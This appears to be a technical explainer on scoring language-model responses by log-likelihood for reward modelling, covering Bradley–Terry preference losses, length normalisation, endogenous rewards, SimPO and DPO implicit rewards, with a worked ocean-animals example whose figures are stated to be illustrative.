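# Log-Likelihood Comparison of Chosen and Rejected Responses as a Reward Signal, With and Without Critiques

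## Preference pairs, likelihoods and the scores compared here

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers who train such models need an automatic way to judge, many thousands of times, which of two answers to a question is better. Log-likelihood comparison scores an answer by the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the answer or to a verdict about it. The usual alternative is a separate model, trained on people's judgements, that takes an answer as input and outputs a single number. Both kinds of score are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that pushes a chatbot towards answers people prefer, and in variants where another model supplies the judgements.

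It is not obvious that a response's probability should work as a score for its quality. A model gives higher probability to text that resembles what it learned from, and many good answers look unusual.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt, $x$, with two responses, one of which a person or a program judged better. The preferred one is the chosen response, $y^+$, and the other is the rejected response, $y^-$. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example simple enough to use with all the methods. The prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." and the rejected one is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins."

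The chosen response has 5 tokens and the rejected one has 11. Tokens are the units of text a language model processes, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. These counts assume that the model splits "Dolphin" into two tokens and treats each comma and full stop as a separate token. A real model's counts may differ slightly. The two responses are real, but all their probabilities and scores, here and in later sections, are invented for illustration.

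The rejected answer is true and more informative than the chosen one. It was rejected because it names three animals when the prompt asked for two. The pair is a useful test because a judge that favors detail gets it wrong. In the example Mahan and colleagues give, a language model not specially trained as a judge picked the longer answer for its detail, while a version trained to judge picked the shorter one.

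"Chosen" means only that a response is better than the alternative shown. The same response could be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses in a pair may be correct, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison.

Preference pairs can come from human labellers, who often mark their preference on a scale, for instance eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers then usually keep only the direction of the preference, not its strength. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, labellers ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. In mathematics, a program can check the final answers and pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, so no labeller is needed. Language models can also act as labellers, which is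 cheaper, though Mahan and colleagues cite evidence that the models' labels can diverge from what people prefer.

Human labels are also flawed. Lambert lists biases toward long answers, certain kinds of formatting, flattery, and the response with the better opening. A score that matches the labels perfectly also reproduces these biases.

### The probability of a text

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a machine learning model that predicts upcoming words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The probability of a whole response follows by the chain rule: multiply the probability of the first token given the prompt by the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end. For a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

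$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}),$$

where $\pi$ stands for the model and $y_{<k}$ for the tokens before position $k$. The model does not have to write the response for this. It runs over the prompt and the finished response together, and at each position one looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Any text can therefore receive a probability, including text by a person or by a different model.

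Jurafsky and Martin work through a small example with a model that looks back only one word, built from transcripts of questions about restaurants. For the sentence "I want English food", the model assigns 0.25 to "I" as the opening word, 0.33 to "want" after "I", 0.0011 to "English" after "want", 0.5 to "food" after "English" and 0.68 to the sentence ending there. The product is 0.000031, which is small mainly because of the 0.0011. The request is grammatical and sensible, but it gets a low probability because callers seldom asked for English food.

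Products of this sort shrink fast. Take a response of 500 tokens to which a model gives an average-looking probability of 0.2 each: the product is about $10^{-349}$, too small for a computer's standard number format, which rounds it to zero. Two long responses would then both score zero and no comparison would be possible. The remedy is to add logarithms where one would otherwise multiply probabilities, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

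$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

This sum is the log-likelihood of the response. It is a manageable −805 for the 500-token response and −10.4 for the restaurant sentence (natural logarithms throughout). A probability never exceeds 1, so its logarithm never exceeds 0, and each further token either lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. Log-likelihoods rank texts in the same order as raw probabilities, with more probable texts closer to zero.

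The final factor in the restaurant example is the probability that the sentence ends. Jurafsky and Martin note that without it, the probabilities of all sentences of a given length would add up to 1, so the model would define a separate distribution for each length. That would make it awkward to compare a 5-token answer with an 11-token one. Chat models have an end marker for the same purpose, and its probability distinguishes "Dolphin and shark." as a complete answer from the same words as the start of a longer one. The counts of 5 and 11 leave out the marker for simplicity.

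### Turning comparisons into scores

Preference data say which of two responses won. A score is a number for one response on its own. The standard bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If one writes each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and divides top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$, the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ becomes

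$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference counts: adding 100 to both scores changes nothing. One can also run the formula backwards, as Mahan and colleagues do, and recover the difference in scores from a preference probability $P$ as $\log(P/(1-P))$.

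To fit scores to data, one looks for the scoring function under which the recorded preferences are most probable. That amounts to minimising, on average over the training pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If a model under training gives the dolphin answer a score of 1.4 and the longer answer 0.4, the difference is 1.0, the predicted probability of the recorded preference is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference has size $1-P$, which is 0.73 in the swapped case and 0.27 in the correct one. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on training.

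The loss does not account for how strongly the labeller preferred one response to the other. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to include this by subtracting a margin from the difference between the two responses' scores, using a larger margin when the labeller saw a larger gap in quality. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements.

Bradley–Terry scores also rest on a stronger assumption, that preferences are transitive. If a judge prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the scores force a preference for A over C of 84%. They cannot represent a judge who has those two preferences but prefers C to A. *Lecture 8*, a set of slides that accompanies Lambert's book, lists such circularity among the known problems with human preferences, along with drift over time, sensitivity to framing, and the reduction of many qualities to one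 number. Developers use the formula anyway because it often predicts held-out judgements well enough to be useful.

The model most often trained with this loss is the scalar-head preference model, an existing language model with one small linear layer, the head, added to it. The head takes the network's internal representation (a long list of numbers) at the last token of the prompt and response, and computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers, using learned weights. Training on preference pairs adjusts the head and usually the network beneath it. Lambert says it is common to train for only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

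The loss does not require a linear head, however. In it, $r$ can be any function that assigns a number to a response, including a log-likelihood. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) train two kinds of reward model from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss. The two differ only in the last step, where one applies a linear head and the other computes its score from the probabilities of the response's tokens. Any difference in how well they score new responses must therefore come from that step.

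### Where a likelihood can be read

The most direct score is the log-likelihood of the response itself. One feeds the model the prompt and "Dolphin and shark.", adds up the log-probabilities of the response's five tokens, does the same for the other answer and compares the sums. A variant, called the implicit reward, measures how much more probable each response is under the trained model than under a second, fixed model.

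A likelihood can also come from a verdict token. The model receives the prompt and both responses, labelled A and B, and is asked to name the better one. The score is the probability it gives to the token "A" relative to "B". With a single response, the model can be asked whether the response is good, and the score is the probability of "Yes". In both cases the model reads and judges the response, but the likelihood of the response's own tokens is not part of the score. If the dolphin answer is labelled A, a model could assign its text a low likelihood and still give "A" a probability of 0.9.

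Both scores can be computed after a critique, in which the model assesses the responses. The later probabilities depend on the critique's text, so a remark that the prompt asked for two animals and B names three should raise the probability of "A".

### Using a score and checking it

A score can rank several responses that a model has sampled for one prompt, so that a program keeps only the best. It can also create new preference pairs without a human labeller, with the higher-scoring of two responses marked as chosen and the other as rejected. And it can be the reward in reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce responses that score higher.

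The measure used for all the scores is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues' definition counts a tie as half. A method that orders 130 of 200 pairs correctly and ties on 10 has an accuracy of 67.5%, and guessing gets 50% on average. Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, not by how much, so it can be used to compare methods whose scores are on different scales, such as a log-likelihood of −805 and a head's output of 1.4.

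Reinforcement learning is less forgiving about size. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced: for each prompt, the model under training writes a group of responses, and each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

the reward's distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation. It then makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more probable and those of responses with negative advantages less probable, while limiting the size of each step and penalising drift away from a fixed reference model.

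GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, which suits scores that come from comparisons, as *DeepSeekMath* observes. This also cancels any constant that all responses to a prompt share, just as the Bradley–Terry formula does. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, can exaggerate small differences. Two responses with rewards of −40.1 and −40.2 receive the same advantages as two with −10 and −90. Much current work on mathematics avoids this problem by using rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the setting that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. If the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, their advantages are zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the group provides no training signal beyond the penalty for drift. Log-likelihoods almost never tie exactly, so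 a group of equally good answers will still have small differences in score, which GRPO scales to the same spread as real differences in quality.

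## The likelihood of the response itself as a score

To score a response by its own likelihood, one needs only a language model, with no judging prompt and no preference data. There are two versions. The summed score is the log-likelihood itself, and the length-normalised score divides it by the number of tokens, $|y|$:

$$s_{\text{sum}}(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad s_{\text{mean}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

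The two scores disagree on the ocean animals. Suppose a model gives the tokens of each answer these log-probabilities:

| Response | Log-probability of each token, in order | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and shark. (chosen) | −3.6, −0.2, −2.0, −2.7, −0.5 | −9.0 | −1.8 |
| Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins. (rejected) | −5.0, −2.0, −0.6, −0.9, −1.6, −0.2, −1.1, −0.3, −0.4, −0.9, −0.2 | −13.2 | −1.2 |

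The summed log-likelihood is 4.2 higher for the chosen answer, which means the model would write it about 67 times as often as the rejected one. The mean, however, is 0.6 higher for the rejected answer. The reversal comes from the six tokens after "sharks" in the rejected answer. A list of sea animals is easy to continue once it has begun, so each of these tokens has a log-probability of only about -0.5, which lowers the answer's sum but raises its mean. These tokens also include the extra animal that led the labeller to reject the answer.

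The instruction to name two animals affects both scores only through the probabilities of particular tokens, such as the comma after "sharks".

### What a likelihood measures

A high likelihood means a response is typical of what followed similar prompts in the training data. Typicality and quality overlap, since garbled or irrelevant answers are rare in most training data and get low likelihoods, but they also differ in several ways.

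The most obvious problem is length. Longer answers tend to have lower sums, which puts thorough ones at a disadvantage. If a typical token has a log-probability of −1.6, ten extra tokens lower the sum by 16, far more than the 4.2 that separates the two answers above. Averaging removes this penalty but lets padding raise the score. Suppose the dolphin answer continued with "These are two animal species that live in the ocean," which adds nothing useful. The model could predict those 11 tokens almost entirely from the prompt. At −0.3 each, they would lower the sum from −9.0 to −12.3 but raise the mean from −1.8 to about −0.8, above that of the rejected answer.

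Familiar phrasing also gets a higher score than unfamiliar phrasing with the same meaning. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "pros and cons" and "cons and pros". The first is probably more common in the training data, so a model may give it a higher probability.

A related problem arises when one idea has several wordings. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out that "computer" and "PC" can express the same answer, which splits its probability between them. Suppose a model gives 0.25 to each of these words and 0.30 to "television". If a multiple-choice question offers only "computer" and "television", the model picks "television", even though the two words for a computer have a combined probability of 0.50. They correct for this by reweighing each option by its a priori likelihood in the context of the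 task.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings cannot change the choice if the total probability of all strings outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the example, 0.45 lies outside the options and the gap is 0.05, so the condition fails. It practically never holds for whole paragraphs, because there are so many ways to write a paragraph that almost all the probability lies outside any two candidates.

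### An early comparison across model sizes

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that how much this matters depends on the task. They compared likelihood ranking with scalar-head preference models, using language models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For likelihood ranking, they trained a model to imitate the good response in each pair, then ranked responses by the mean log-probability of their tokens. They trained the preference models on both responses, with the Bradley–Terry loss.

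The preference models did much better on tasks with degrees of quality, and their lead tended to grow with model size. These tasks were choosing the better of two summaries, picking the most sensible continuation of an event, and judging which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it. The summary data had 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs, which human workers had ranked.

On tasks with a right and a wrong answer, the two methods performed about equally well. One such task used about 500,000 Python functions from public code repositories. Askell and colleagues had models write new versions of each function and ran tests to see which were correct. At evaluation they drew 100 samples per function, ranked them by each method and checked how often the top-ranked sample was correct. Some preference models did not improve steadily as they chose from more samples, which the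 team calls a robustness failure.

They attribute the gap on ranked tasks to imitation's poor use of ranked data. Training only on the very best examples leaves little data, while training on many examples teaches the model to imitate mediocre ones too. For code, the likelihood baseline was unusually strong because the models had already seen a lot of Python. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score, because the preference models learned from bad responses that the imitation models never saw.

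Askell and colleagues used the sum of log-probabilities as the training loss but ranked responses by the mean. They report that averaging significantly improved accuracy on their data when responses differed in length, although the mean ranks the ocean pair incorrectly.

### The argument that a pretrained model contains a reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim for likelihoods in *Generalist Reward Models*. They argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. They treat writing as a sequence of decisions, where the state $s_h$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action $a_h$ is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. This description lacks only a reward function, which has to come from data (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large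 Language Model Post-Training*, 2025).

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an expert acted well and looks for a reward that would explain the expert's choices. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) had already used this approach to fine-tune language models and extract rewards. Li and colleagues added a way to extract a reward from an existing model with no further training.

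They start from the logits, the raw numbers $f(s,a)$ that a model computes for every token in its vocabulary before turning them into probabilities. Define the value of a state as

$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{f(s,a)}.$$

The model's probability for a token is $e^{f(s,a)}$ divided by the sum of such terms over the vocabulary, so

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = f(s,a) - V(s).$$

(Li and colleagues include a temperature $\alpha$, which is 1 here.)

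The next ingredient is the soft Q-function, $Q(s,a)$. It gives the reward for an action plus the value of the state that follows, in a version of reinforcement learning that also pays the agent for keeping its choices varied. In that setting, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. To explain an expert's text, one therefore looks for the $Q$ under which

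$$\sum_h \Big[ Q(s_h,a_h) - \log \sum_a e^{Q(s_h,a)} \Big]$$

is largest, summed over all the training texts. Each bracket is the log-probability of the token the expert wrote, so the objective is the same as next-token prediction. A model that maximises one also maximises the other, and its logits are a valid soft Q-function.

By definition, $Q(s_h,a_h) = r(s_h,a_h) + V(s_{h+1})$. Putting the logits in place of $Q$ and solving for the reward gives

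$$r(s_h,a_h) = f(s_h,a_h) - V(s_{h+1}) = \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1}).$$

Now add up the rewards of a complete answer with $H$ tokens, without discounting later ones. Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(s_1) - V(s_{H+1}).$$

The final value is zero by convention, since nothing follows a finished answer. The first state is the prompt, which both answers share, so $V(s_1)$ cancels when one compares them:

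$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x).$$

If the prompt about ocean animals has a value of 12.0, the two answers have total rewards of 3.0 and −1.2. The difference is 4.2, the same as the likelihood gap. Comparing finished answers by endogenous reward is therefore equivalent to comparing them by summed score, including its length penalty.

### What the derivation leaves open

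The algebra works for any model of this form, including one trained on spam. It shows that the model's behaviour is optimal for some reward, but whether people would endorse that reward depends on the data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, states the premise that the training text must consist of near-optimal demonstrations by experts. That is plausible for a carefully chosen set of good answers but much less so for web pages, whose authors had many aims and often made mistakes. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, call the resulting problem mimetic bias, because the reward measures how likely a reasoning step is rather than whether it follows.

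Li and colleagues also prove an error bound. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between the expert's and the model's log-probability for any token in any context, then for an answer of $H$ tokens, the preference probabilities implied by the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most $H\varepsilon/2$. Even if one grants the premise about experts, this gives little assurance for answers of ordinary length. Probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so for a 500-token answer the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.004. If the model's probability for even one token is off by 10%, $\varepsilon$ is already about 0.1, and the bound is uninformative for answers longer than about 20 tokens.

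The rewards of single tokens are less reliable than their total. Adding 5 to every logit in one context leaves all the probabilities there unchanged, so next-token training does not favor either version. But the change raises $V$ for that context by 5, lowers the reward of the token before it, and raises the reward of the token after it. These shifts cancel in the undiscounted total but not in a weighted total, which the experiments use.

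### How accurate the endogenous reward is

Li and colleagues computed the reward with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs. They compared it with trained reward models and with prompts that ask the same chat model for a verdict. These are the accuracies in per cent, with their method under its name, EndoRM:

| Method | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
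|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoRM | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Yes/No verdict on one response | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |
| Yes/No verdict on a pair | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 61.4 |

It is striking that an untrained score matches the trained models on average. EndoRM leads by more than 13 points on chat but trails both trained models on mathematics and code, where a fluent answer can easily be wrong. The size of its lead over Skywork depends on how the scores are averaged. EndoRM scores 70.2 when averaged over the three levels of difficulty and about 71.5 when averaged over the four columns, while Skywork scores 70.1 either way.

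The prompted baselines may be weaker than they need to be. A third one, which asks for a score from 1 to 10, is right on 15.5% of the code pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because whole-number scores often tie and the evaluation counted ties as errors. The chat model is also instruction-tuned, so its likelihoods may already reflect training on preferences as well as next-token prediction.

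More importantly, these figures test a weighted likelihood gap rather than the raw one. According to an appendix, the experiments gave later tokens less weight. On RM-Bench, each token counts 0.93 times as much as the one before, down to a floor of 0.03, so in a 500-token answer the first 49 tokens carry slightly more weight than the other 451 together. This weakens the length penalty considerably and makes the score depend heavily on how an answer begins. The values of the intermediate states also no longer cancel, so the sum does not telescope and the derivation does not support the score used in the benchmark.

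*RMGAP* (2026), a later benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, implements EndoRM more simply, leaving out the state values and summing the log-probabilities with the same factor of 0.93. On the ocean pair this gives scores of −8.1 and −11.1, so the chosen answer's lead shrinks from 4.2 to about 3.1.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports using likelihoods as scores. They scored answers from four fields, putting a description of one of the fields before the prompt. With the academic description, accuracy was 76.9% on academic preferences and 52.6% on entertainment preferences. With the entertainment description, it was 72.1% on entertainment preferences and 30.4% on academic ones. An answer's likelihood depends on the context, so a user can steer the score by describing the kind of answer they want. Steering does not remove errors that the model has learned,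 though. Li and colleagues warn that a model could reward itself for answers that fit its learned patterns but are false or harmful.

### Training likelihoods to follow preferences

So far the likelihoods have come from models that did not learn from the rejected answers. One can instead train a model until its likelihoods rank preference pairs correctly. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, do this with the length-normalised score. They multiply the mean log-likelihood by a constant $\beta$, put it into the Bradley–Terry loss and require the chosen response to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

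$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi(y^- \mid x) - \gamma \right).$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, both in the range they recommend, the ocean answers have rewards of −3.6 and −2.4. The chosen answer's reward is 1.2 lower when it should be 1 higher, so the loss is 2.31. With the plain sum and no margin, the loss would be only 0.015, because the chosen answer is shorter and already leads by 4.2. A model trained on the sum therefore learns little from pairs with a short chosen answer and most from pairs with a long one, whose probability it has to inflate to overcome the length penalty.

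When Meng and colleagues removed the length normalisation, the model wrote long, repetitive text. On held-out data, the rank correlation between a response's mean log-likelihood and its length was 0.82 without normalisation and 0.34 with it. The unnormalised score penalises length when it is computed with a fixed model, but training on it produced longer responses.

Meng and colleagues mainly compare their method with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on the same kind of pairs but uses the implicit reward, measured against a reference model. They argue that the training reward should match the likelihoods a model uses to generate text. After DPO training, the rejected response had the higher mean log-likelihood in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly.

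They tested both methods on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. These are the win rates in per cent, after a correction for length:

| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | SimPO without length normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 19.1 |
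| Llama-3-Base 8B | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | – |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | – |

SimPO wins in all four settings, but without the normalisation it does worse than DPO in both settings where Meng and colleagues tried removing it. The margin $\gamma$ matters less. As they increased it, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising while the win rate rose and then fell. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a limited measure, since a model can get better at ranking answers while the answers it writes get worse.

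Gu and colleagues use the same length-normalised score to pass preferences from a large teacher model to a small student. They derive the summed score by the same telescoping argument as Li and colleagues, then divide by length to avoid a length bias. The division is a practical fix that does not follow from the derivation.

In Preference-Aligned Distillation, the student model generates several answers to a prompt, and the student and teacher each score every answer by its mean log-likelihood. An extension of the Bradley–Terry model to lists converts each model's scores into a probability for every possible ranking of the answers. The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities, which reflect both which answers the teacher prefers and how strongly.

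Gu and colleagues combine the teacher's likelihood for each answer with its response to a multiple-choice question. They present the answers as options and mix the log-probability of each option's letter into the teacher's score. Suppose the teacher gives the letter for the dolphin answer a probability of 0.9 and the other letter 0.1. With equal weights, the dolphin answer scores −0.95 and the longer one −1.75, which reverses their ranking by mean likelihood.

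Distillation from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 teacher raised a 2-billion-parameter student's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.5% to 49.6%. SimPO brought the same student to 44.9%, and the teacher reached 55.3%. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 student, distillation's lead over SimPO was smaller, 33.6% against 32.7%. Distillation used both the likelihood and the verdict, so these gains cannot be credited to the likelihood score alone.

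## Likelihood relative to a reference model

A response's likelihood reflects how common its wording is as well as how good it is. To separate the two, one can compare a model trained on preferences with the model as it was before that training. Both give a low probability to unusual phrasing, so most of what differs between them comes from the preference data. The implicit reward measures this difference:

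$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this score from the objective that RLHF already used. The result was DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

### From the RLHF objective to a reward

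RLHF usually trains a model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model. For a prompt $x$ it looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

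Both terms are averages over the responses that $\pi$ writes, so they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, but over all possible responses it adds up to some number $Z(x)$ instead of 1. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution,

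$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best model is $\pi_r$. Its probabilities are those of the reference model, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward.

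This solution is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and is far too expensive to compute. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then replace $\pi_r$ with the model they are training and put the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss:

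$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the implicit margin. A model that minimises this loss learns a reward and becomes the best model for that reward at the same time. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the form is general. Under mild assumptions, any reward function differs from some implicit reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and that amount changes neither the preferences nor the best model.

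Dropping $Z(x)$ leaves implicit rewards for different prompts without a common zero point, so an answer with a reward of 2 for one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer with a reward of 1 for another. This does not affect pairwise accuracy or GRPO, because both compare responses to the same prompt.

### What the reference removes

For the ocean animals, take the log-likelihoods of −9.0 and −13.2 as those of a DPO-trained model, and suppose the reference model gives −10.0 and −13.0:

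| Response | Trained model | Reference model | Log-ratio | Reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and shark. (chosen) | −9.0 | −10.0 | +1.0 | +0.10 |
| Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins. (rejected) | −13.2 | −13.0 | −0.2 | −0.02 |

The trained model's log-likelihood gap between the chosen and rejected answers is 4.2, but 3.0 of that was already present in the reference model, which favored the shorter answer before it had seen any preferences. Only 1.2 comes from training. Multiplying this by $\beta = 0.1$ gives a margin of 0.12, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 53% for the chosen answer. At this $\beta$, even such a slight preference corresponds to an increase in the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one from 20:1 to 67:1.

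Padding also loses its advantage. If both models assign the same probability to the filler sentence from the earlier example, adding it does not change the log-ratio. The same is true of an unusual phrase such as "cons and pros".

The correction is incomplete because it removes only what the two models share. If the chosen responses in the training data tend to be long, DPO can make the model favor long answers in general, and the ratio will then reward length. The log-ratio is still a sum over tokens, so its size tends to grow with response length.

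### Rewards for single tokens

Like the log-likelihood, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Each term can serve as the reward for one token. For the dolphin answer, the log-ratio of +1.0 might divide like this:

| | Dol | phin | and | shark | . | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
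| Trained model | −3.6 | −0.2 | −2.0 | −2.7 | −0.5 | −9.0 |
| Reference model | −3.8 | −0.2 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −1.2 | −10.0 |
| Log-ratio | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 |

Most of the reward falls on the full stop, where the answer ends after two animals. A single score for the whole answer cannot show this.

Scoring each step would be most useful in long mathematical solutions, where an error in one step can ruin the result. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. Process models normally need a label for every step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that these labels can be avoided by training an outcome model whose score is the log-ratio, then using the terms for each step as that step's score.

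Their argument concerns the partial sum up to token $t$, written $q_t$. Suppose the reference model continues the response from that point, and average $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over its continuations. The part of the ratio before the cut is fixed. In the part after it, the reference model's probabilities cancel, which leaves the trained model's probabilities of all continuations, and these add up to 1. The average is therefore equal to the ratio at the cut, and

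$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\Big].$$

The partial sum is thus a kind of average of the final reward over the ways the response might continue, with more weight on the better continuations. A step's reward is the change in this average. However, the identity holds for any two language models, including badly trained ones. It guarantees only that the partial sums are consistent with the model's own final score, which may be wrong.

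To test the idea, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a reward model on about 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, using only whether each solution reached the correct answer. They then had three language models write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each test problem, and the reward model picked one. A single solution was correct 39.1% of the time on average. Picking with the DPO-trained model raised this to 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling many continuations from it. A variant that treats the logistic function of the reward as the probability that the answer is correct reached 48.4%. Collecting data and training took 38.8 times as much computation for Math-Shepherd as for this variant.

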